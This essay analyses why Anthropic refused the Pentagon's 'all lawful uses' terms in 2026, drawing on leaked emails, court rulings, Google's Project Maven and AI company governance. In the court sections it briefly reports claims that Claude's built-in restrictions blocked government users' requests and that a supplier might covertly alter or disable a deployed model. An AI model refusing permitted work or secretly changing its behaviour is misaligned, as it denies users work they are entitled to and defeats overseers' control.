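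We have to weigh these costs against what Anthropic gained. In the March survey by Change Research, more voters sided with Anthropic than with Hegseth. Hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the kind of people Anthropic wants to hire, had signed the open letter against the Pentagon's tactics. It is unclear how many customers or recruits the refusal brought in, but we can work out how much revenue it would have had to generate to cover the loss. Annualised revenue rose by $33 billion between February and June. The refusal would have had to cause 0.3% of that increase to replace the whole Pentagon award, or about 9% to make up for a loss of $3 billion.

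The first of these seems easy to believe, and the second is possible. The refusal may well have been good business. This should make us more cautious about the next company that refuses, because it will have seen what happened to Anthropic and can expect a larger benefit. It changes our view of Anthropic's motive much less, because Amodei had to decide without knowing how the year would go.

### Principle, brand, bargaining or politics

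Anthropic defended the two limits in private as well as in public and kept them after the punishment, as we would expect if it acted on principle. Amodei was arguing for them in emails before newspapers began to cover the talks. Anthropic told the California court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

A company protecting its brand could have written the same sentence. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so it could have lost customers and staff by giving in. The benefit $B$ should include those avoided losses as well as any new business. Brand protection is therefore a serious rival explanation, and in some ways a better one than greed for the next contract. A company protecting its brand might also hold firm in private, because it would expect the terms to leak. But Anthropic would have had to weigh its brand against a threat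 to billions of dollars in sales, and many of its business customers cared more about good relations with the government than about limits on weapons.

Anthropic was also bargaining. Amodei wrote that he hoped the Pentagon would reconsider, and that his "strong preference" was to keep serving it. By refusing in public, he made it harder for himself to back down, which helps a negotiator because the other side can see it. Michael complained that Anthropic had used the talks for its own public relations. But the bargaining doesn't tell us why Anthropic wanted the limits, because a company that believed in them would bargain for them too.

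A political quarrel explains the government's behaviour better than it explains Anthropic's. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", but it had accepted the 2025 award from his administration and agreed to sell Claude Gov across the government. It kept trying to work with officials after they excluded it. In April, it briefed several agencies on its Mythos model before releasing the model outside the company, and it put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. A company that refused out of hostility to Trump would probably have done less for his government. Amodei may still have enjoyed standing up to Hegseth, but that alone would not explain two limits that were already in Anthropic's terms.

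The company most likely refused partly on principle and partly to protect its brand. The refusal is strong evidence that it cares about more than this year's revenue. It is much weaker evidence against a patient commercial motive, because a company could expect a reputation for keeping its limits to be worth more than the Pentagon's business.

### What Anthropic went on supplying

Anthropic's refusal covered very little of what the military did with Claude. According to PPC Land, Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted about 98 to 99% of uses. By January 2026, Anthropic's military terms permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei also called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy".

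That figure counts types of use, not how much harm each could do, but it is still evidence about motive. A limit on 1 or 2% of uses costs a company little revenue as long as the customer tolerates it, so any company could afford one. Once the customer stopped tolerating it, Anthropic risked the other 98 or 99% to keep the limit, which would be a strange choice for a company that was only after sales.

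The reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons. Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school, but he has said that such use would not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

Amodei's defence is correct about the wording. But he supported the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that today's AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. If so, it will also make mistakes when it suggests targets to an officer, and the officer has to catch them. An officer with hours to check one building against recent photographs probably will, but one with a few minutes to approve a long list may not. Anthropic couldn't see which of these was happening. A company whose motive was to prevent unreliable AI from killing people should have wanted to know and asked for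 some way to find out.

Asking about military use may have hurt Anthropic. An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation while talking to a software vendor, and Michael later gave this as one of the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting the company. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the ethics of the operation or something else. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection. A supplier that expects questions to cause distrust will ask fewer of them, which is bad for safety even if the supplier has good motives.

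The refusal also did not take Claude out of the war. Amodei promised to keep it available to the military for as long as a handover required, to avoid disrupting operations. This fits his stated reason, since he wants democracies to win. People who think the war was wrong will be unimpressed by the refusal for this reason, but Anthropic had never claimed to share their view.

### Why OpenAI's choice isn't a clean comparison

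OpenAI announced that its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, nearly the same limits as Anthropic's, and then signed. This may look like an experiment in which two companies with the same principles faced the same demand and only one meant what it said.

The two companies did not face the same demand. OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause together with other wording on surveillance and weapons, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon ever offered Anthropic the same combination. Anthropic had only its contract's wording to rely on, while OpenAI was also counting on its cloud safeguards. A company that trusts those safeguards can accept looser wording and still care just as much about the result. OpenAI's impression that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal would also have made looser wording easier to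 accept.

The companies also had different things to gain and lose. Anthropic was defending limits it already had, and the Pentagon was threatening to take away its existing business. The Pentagon was offering OpenAI new classified work. OpenAI signed on the day the government punished Anthropic, so it knew that refusing could lead to punishment. But the Pentagon had just lost its main supplier of classified AI and needed a replacement, which should have made it easier for OpenAI to get good terms.

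On February 24, Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If OpenAI was one of them, his remark is awkward for the company, because it would mean that OpenAI either raised its red lines with the Pentagon only in the last three days, after he spoke, or had raised them earlier without Hegseth noticing. But he was trying to pressure Amodei at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

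OpenAI's signature is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a safety motive. It may have thought that its safeguards would work and that the Pentagon would otherwise turn to a supplier with none. But OpenAI also gave up nothing that we know of when it announced its limits, and it gained a customer. Its red lines have not yet been tested as Anthropic's were. That would happen if the Pentagon asked for a use that OpenAI's contract allows but its red lines forbid, such as directing an autonomous weapon for which no law or policy requires human control.

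## Internal messages and court findings

Private messages can be better evidence of motive than public statements such as press releases, because executives may need their colleagues to know the truth. For example, a sales manager has little reason to lie to the finance team about what a contract will earn, since a false figure would damage the company's own plans. But this holds only if outsiders see a fair sample of the messages and the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them.

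Outsiders seldom get a fair sample, because litigants file the messages that help their case and leakers pass on the ones that made them angry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 10,000 at a well-meaning company sounds damning out of context, and that staff send 50,000 messages about a military contract. The probability that at least one of them sounds damning is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50000}\approx 0.993.$$

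Suppose one message in 10,000 looks damning at a well-meaning company and one in 1,000 does at a cynical company. A leaker searching a large archive would almost certainly find one at either company, so a single leaked message barely distinguishes them. A random sample of 1,000 messages would be more useful, since on average it would contain one damning message from the cynical company and 0.1 from the well-meaning one. A few messages, such as an order to hide a known breach, are so unlikely at a well-meaning company that one is enough to tell the two apart.

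Executives also know that a court may order them to hand over their email, so a careful executive can write flattering emails for the record and discuss everything else by phone.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

On June 30, 2026, the emails between Amodei and Michael became public in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei consistently asked for guardrails against fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful uses".

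The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes some of the emails. Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, and that lawmakers did not have such abilities in mind when they wrote the current rules. On January 15 he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in detail. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

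Amodei defended the same two limits in private and in public, on largely the same grounds. His emphasis differed a little, in that he wrote to Michael mostly about how the models behave but appealed publicly to conscience and democratic values. We would expect this from someone trying to persuade a defence official, who might not care about Anthropic's conscience.

The match is good evidence against the cynical explanation that Anthropic defended its limits in public to win praise while offering to trade them away in private. It is much weaker evidence of why Anthropic wanted the limits. Amodei was writing to the other side in a negotiation, so he would have chosen the reasons most likely to persuade them. Newspapers were also describing the talks by January, so both men had reason to expect that their emails might leak.

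The most useful messages are missing. We don't know what Amodei told his board or investors about the likely cost, whether anyone at Anthropic argued for giving in, or what Michael told Hegseth. The two sides also met in person, and Michael's claim that the military would have to phone Anthropic for permission to cross a red line is based on his memory of one of those meetings.

On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email comes from an exhibit that Anthropic filed. The government had an innocent reason to leave it out of the record it compiled, since Michael wrote it after the decision that the record was meant to document. But it was one of the most damaging emails for the government, and only Anthropic had a reason to produce it.

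### Amodei's memo about OpenAI

On February 27, hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, Amodei sent his staff an angry memo. The Information, a technology news site, published it on March 4. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public was "straight up lies". He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal mainly to placate its employees, whereas Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. He thought the government disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

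Amodei had no access to OpenAI's deliberations and was competing with it for customers and staff, so his memo is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives. He also wrote it before OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms on March 2. The wording of OpenAI's contract is a better test of whether its safeguards were theatre.

The memo is more useful as evidence about Anthropic. According to the memo, as reported by the Financial Times, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that this phrase covered exactly the use Anthropic feared most. A company that only wanted credit for having a surveillance limit could have deleted the phrase and kept both the limit and the customer, and few outsiders would have noticed. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of a safety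 motive than anything it said in public. But the account is Amodei's own, and he wrote it for employees whose loyalty he needed at the time. The drafts he and Michael exchanged could confirm it.

On March 5, in his public letter about the dispute, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of a series of bad announcements and that it did not reflect his considered views. He did not identify any claim in it as false. He had good reasons to be conciliatory, since Michael had just told him that a deal was close and customers were worried. Even so, the memo may not have been what he really believed, because angry people exaggerate, and he may have thought better of some of it within a week.

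### Google and Project Maven

Google's leaked emails about Project Maven were between colleagues, so they come closer to showing how a company reasons in private. In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI that would help the Pentagon pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. It worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and neither Google nor the Pentagon announced its role.

That month, Google staff discussed by email how to present the contract to the public. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, advised them to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She warned that weaponised AI would be "red meat to the media". When The New York Times published the emails in May 2018, Li told the newspaper that working on any project to weaponise AI was deeply against her principles.

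Li's email shows that she expected people to object and wanted Google to avoid the subject. It doesn't show that she thought the work was wrong, or that publicity was all she cared about. She gave advice about publicity because her colleagues had asked for it. To judge her motives, we would also need to see what she wrote to any colleague who asked whether Google should take the contract at all.

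In other emails, which The Intercept obtained, Google's sales staff expected the work to bring in $15 million at first and eventually as much as $250 million a year. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. The sales forecasts are better evidence than Li's email because the sales staff wrote them to inform colleagues, although salespeople tend to be optimistic. They suggest that Google had a strong commercial motive for joining Maven and that it gave its own staff too low a figure.

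Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google published its AI principles six days later.

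### How courts infer a motive

Courts often have to decide why somebody acted. Their basic rule is *but-for causation*, under which a motive caused a decision if the decision would not have happened without it, with everything else the same.

People often have several motives. Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher, told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. He had also made obscene gestures at students. When the school board declined to renew his contract, it cited both incidents. The US Supreme Court held in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977) that Doyle had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Without this second step, a teacher who would have lost his job anyway could have kept it because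 of his protected speech.

This test shifts the burden of proof to the board, which knows most about the decision. The board loses if it can't show that the gestures alone would have been enough.

On the same day, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, the court told judges to look for evidence of a hidden purpose in the history behind a decision, the sequence of events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers said at the time. It would look suspicious, for example, if a town had always allowed flats on a site but banned them on learning who would live there. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. But it had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and followed its usual procedure, so the challengers failed to prove a racial motive.

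Two courts used this kind of evidence in ruling on Anthropic's lawsuits. Both were judging the government's motive for excluding Anthropic, and neither had to decide why Anthropic wanted its limits. The First Amendment protects a company's speech on public issues whether the company is sincere or advertising itself. Neither Anthropic's victory in California nor its defeat in Washington is therefore a finding on whether it has a safety motive.

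### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on officials' statements at the time. When Hegseth announced the exclusion, he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote the only analysis behind the formal designation, a four-page memo dated March 2. One reason he gave was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

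The sequence of events also supported her conclusion. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits in place for two years and had given the company a high security clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until after newspapers had reported the dispute. Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei publicly refused.

The Pentagon also departed from normal procedure. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a commentary on the appeals court's cases, contrasts what the department did with winding down its relationship with Anthropic. Hegseth announced the designation on social media before the formal process had begun. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company. The law Hegseth used required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives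 the department had considered.

The government's main security argument was Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's executives testified in writing that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. That risk is more plausible, but they emphasised it only after the original argument had failed. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael was still pursuing a contract on March 4 and the White House later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

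The government argued that it would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had refused in silence. Under the *Mt. Healthy* test, this argument would have succeeded if the government had proved it. Lin replied that the government had to show that it *would* have made the same decision, not just that it *could* have.

One of her reasons for rejecting the argument is weak. The government's lawyers said in a later filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin inferred from this that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27. But Hegseth had told Amodei three days earlier that Anthropic would be punished if it did not accept them. What officials told Anthropic before the decision is better evidence of their motive than an argument their lawyers made months later.

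Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court, criticised the ruling for a different reason. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers, but the measures she was ruling on went much further.

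### The appeals court's reading of the timeline

On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company. But they found "no causal connection between the two", in a passage that Reason reprinted.

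Katsas concluded from the timeline that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its speech, had caused its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and then tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted against Anthropic only when the company gave its final refusal.

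The two courts also read Hegseth's announcement differently. Lin emphasised its attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. Katsas wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He pointed instead to Hegseth's demand for full access for every lawful purpose and complaint that Anthropic's conduct was a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon.

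The timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered. It is hard to believe Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic if it had accepted the terms by the deadline. But an event can have more than one but-for cause, and the exclusion may have required both the refusal and a public quarrel. If so, Katsas was right that the refusal was a cause, and Lin was right that the speech was one too.

To tell them apart, we would need to know what happens to a company that refuses quietly. Anthropic refused quietly for some weeks before the press coverage, and the record contains no threat from that period, which supports Lin. But the talks were still going on, so officials may have been waiting to see whether Anthropic would give in. Hegseth threatened the company on February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement but weeks after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Amodei then refused and published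 his refusal on the same day, so we can't tell from the timing of the punishment whether the refusal or its publication provoked it.

The courts also reviewed different decisions. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and a designation under one law. The appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain under another law. A customer who distrusts a supplier might well stop using its product, but would have much less reason to tell others to stop. The broader measures look more like punishment, so the evidence of retaliation was probably stronger in Lin's case.

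Deference to the military also made a difference. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. At the hearing in May, he and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the blacklisting, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left distrust of Anthropic as the remaining justification, which raised the question of where the distrust came from.

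The appeals court's opinion also gives more weight to past incidents. Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

### Two statutes, a dissent and the appeals

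Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so there were two cases. The law in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law in the appeals court's case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The appeals court could therefore rule for the Pentagon without finding that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

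Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law did not authorise the exclusion. She read it as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. She thought the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). She did not need to decide whether the government had retaliated. Of the three judges who decided that question in these rulings, Lin found retaliation, while Katsas and Rao found none.

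The judges drew different conclusions about motive from many of the same emails, posts and dates. The different wording of the two laws can't explain that disagreement, because the First Amendment applies equally to both.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. It also argued that the Pentagon should have let it respond before the exclusion, and that the majority had overlooked retaliation that was plain from Hegseth's own words. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted a rehearing based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

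The government has its own appeal in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, against the March 26 order that suspended its measures. When Lin ruled in August, that appeal was on hold because both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Applying the factors to Google's withdrawal

An outsider can apply the *Arlington Heights* factors to a company's decision. Google's decision to leave Project Maven is a good test case because there are leaks about its plans as well as public statements.

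| Factor | Evidence about Google | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| History | Google took the contract, kept quiet about it and expected it to grow | It had no firm objection to military work |
| Sequence of events | Publicity, the staff letter and resignations came before the withdrawal | Pressure played a part |
| Departure from normal practice | Google gave up a contract that its sales staff expected to grow | It had a strong reason to leave |
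| Statements at the time | Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company | Pressure played a part |

The *Mt. Healthy* question here is whether Google would have withdrawn without the protest. Nothing in the emails suggests that it was planning to, so the protest was probably a but-for cause. The executives' motive is still unclear, because the letter may have persuaded them that the work was wrong, or they may have feared losing engineers, and either would have led to the same events. Google's return to military work supports the second explanation, but executives can also change their minds about ethics, and some of the people in charge were different by then.

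A legal test is also harder to apply without a court's power to compel evidence. The government had to compile a record of its decision for Lin, and Michael had to defend his memo in written declarations under penalty of perjury. When the record contained no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, Lin could reasonably conclude that the government had none. Google never had to produce its records on Maven, so if the leaked emails contain no ethical debate among executives, there may have been none, or the leaker may not have had access to it.

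An outsider can't shift the burden of proof to a company either. Judge Lin could rule against the government because it failed to show that it would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent. Nobody can require Google to show what it would have done without the protest. Google's silence isn't an admission, since companies also refuse to discuss innocent decisions.

Departures from procedure are also harder to identify in a company. Federal law and Pentagon regulations set out the steps Hegseth had to take. A company makes most of its own rules for choosing customers, rarely publishes them and can change them at any time. This test works better on companies that commit to a procedure in advance, as Anthropic did by requiring its board to approve changes to its scaling policy.

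Courts use these legal tests to identify motives that the law forbids, such as punishing speech or excluding people by race, but the law allows a company to be motivated by money. Even all of Google's emails, with sworn testimony from Greene and Li, might show only that the executives worried about both the ethics of the work and the loss of their engineers, and never had to choose between those concerns.

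## Governance, money and staff

As far as outsiders know, Google's executives did not need anyone's permission to leave Project Maven or to later resume military work. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body outside management that is meant to keep the company to its mission. The members' motives matter too if the body can stop a military contract, but if it can only advise, the executives make the decision.

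### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI's operating business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. The filing gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

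That duty leaves directors wide discretion. Under Delaware's statute, they meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that a sensible person could approve. Anthropic's board could probably have lawfully accepted or refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. The family of someone killed in an airstrike could not sue under this law, however badly the company had balanced their interests. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so shareholders there would need about 22,500 shares. OpenAI isn't listed, so at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, its shareholders would have needed a stake of $10 billion.

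A developer's legal status as a public benefit corporation makes it easier for directors to refuse a military sale for safety reasons. As TechCrunch explained in October, the status protects a board from angry investors when it puts AI safety ahead of shareholder value. Directors who have no safety motive can ignore that protection.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted a stricter rule, agreeing with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. The rule would matter a great deal if it covered military contracts, but the board could easily treat a contract as an ordinary business question outside the rule.

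Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024. Keeping it would have required very little of the company, so giving up the status is stronger evidence about a company than having it. However, xAI may have just wanted less paperwork.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic. It has a special class of stock that pays nothing but elects four of the company's seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects the remaining three directors, so the founders can outvote public shareholders but can choose only a minority of the board.

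The Trust's majority has been less secure than it appears from these numbers. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and the seat was still empty in October, which left three directors from the Trust and three others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei's side would have won if the board had split evenly over a military contract.

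When the Trust fills one particular seat of its four, or removes the director in it without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Suppose the founders' three directors and the director in this seat support a contract that the Trust opposes. If the Trust tries to remove that fourth director, the committee objects, and the employees vote to keep the director, the contract's supporters still have four of the seven votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

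This arrangement gives the trustees no direct veto over a contract. They advise the company's leaders on major decisions, and if the leaders ignore them, they can replace directors, who can then instruct or replace the chief executive. This process could change a policy that lasts for years, but it would have been far too slow in February 2026, when Hegseth gave Anthropic three days.

It isn't even clear that the board has to decide such things. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. According to loops, the trustees do get advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Giving the Pentagon a copy of Claude's weights might count as a transfer, but giving it access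 through the cloud probably wouldn't.

Much therefore depends on who the trustees are, which Frazier called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs, who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence. Two of the four, Fontaine and Stubbs, have close ties to national security.

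Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that Fontaine's place on the Trust lets the security establishment influence Anthropic without buying the company. A trustee from that world may well find military work more natural than most people do, but he may also be the only trustee who would notice a dangerous clause. Fontaine's presence didn't stop Anthropic from refusing the Pentagon, so the establishment can't have as much control as the article's title implies. His presence may, however, have made the other 98 or 99% of military uses easier to accept.

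The more serious worry about the trustees' independence is how they are appointed and what they do after leaving. They choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nobody has suggested that he was lenient with the company beforehand. But a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its executives, even without owning any shares.

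Anthropic also has an advisory council of former senators and security officials. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) asked the members to help find "high-impact applications" for the United States and its allies, and to support standards for responsible use. Finding applications is closer to sales than to oversight, and the announcement gave the council no power to block an application.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

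OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. On paper, that is more control than Anthropic's Trust has. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who therefore has some means of holding the company to it.

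Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote. Both arrangements are sensible precautions, but two people can't do much if the other directors disagree.

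The committee can halt releases, but OpenAI could sell an already released model to an army without a new release. A version adapted for classified work might count as a new release, but the memorandum's public description doesn't make this clear. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What an outside body could do about a military sale |
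|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four, and the founders' vote decides three | Advise against it, or replace directors |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints all of them | Halt a model's release, or replace directors |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders, with the two founders holding most of the votes | Nothing beyond an ordinary board's powers |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Nothing beyond an ordinary board's powers |

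DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once sought a structure of this kind. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. They later spent years asking for a more independent legal status, which Google refused in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. No outside body was responsible for upholding the promise when Google's view of military work changed. Google now sells Gemini, which DeepMind develops, to the Pentagon.

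Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have handled the Pentagon differently because of their structures as well as their values. Nobody can test this with only two companies that faced different demands. The two explanations also overlap, because founders choose a structure partly for the motives they have at the time. A founder who gives up control of the board makes a sacrifice. Anthropic's founders gave up some control when they created the Trust, then secured 50.1% of the general vote when they sold shares to the public. They may have wanted that share to protect the mission from investors or just to stay in charge, since it serves both purposes.

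### Powers that nobody has seen used

Neither the Trust, the foundation nor the safety committee is known to have approved, changed or blocked a military contract. The Trust has, however, appointed directors. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, the chair of the Trust credited it with putting Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on the board.

The trustees' power may have an effect even if they never use it. If Amodei knows that the trustees would object to a contract, he won't propose it, and outsiders will see no dispute. Outsiders will also see no dispute if the trustees agree with every contract, aren't told about the contracts, or know they would lose.

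The Trust was created in 2023, and its public silence since then is weak evidence that it is ineffective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective Trust would intervene publicly in 10% of years and an ineffective one in 1%. The chance of three years without a public intervention would then be 73% (0.9³) for the effective Trust and 97% (0.99³) for the ineffective one, a ratio of only 1.3. A single draft contract that management changed after a trustee complained would be far better evidence of the Trust's effectiveness.

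On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's old board used its strongest power and fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Staff revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the decision, not concern about AI safety, so the firing did not test anyone's safety motives. But it is a good reason to doubt that a legal right to remove a chief executive will be enough when the staff and investors both want to keep him.

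### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share-offering filing is better evidence than an ordinary press release because, under US securities law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over false statements or important omissions in its registration statement. However, this encourages companies to list too many risks, since they may have to pay damages for leaving one out but lose almost nothing by adding more. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks.

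The filing therefore contains remarkable warnings that we shouldn't overrate. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Few firms would want to write that, but Anthropic had been saying it for years, and leaving it out would have given a future plaintiff an easy case.

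On military customers, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states and said it was committed to working with free societies to counteract this. This matches its public argument about democracies but is a safer version of it, because Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over a surveillance limit that concerned a democratic government. Anthropic also warned that the designation might reduce its revenue, and told investors that selling to government agencies is risky because a government can change its view of the company, Business Standard reported.

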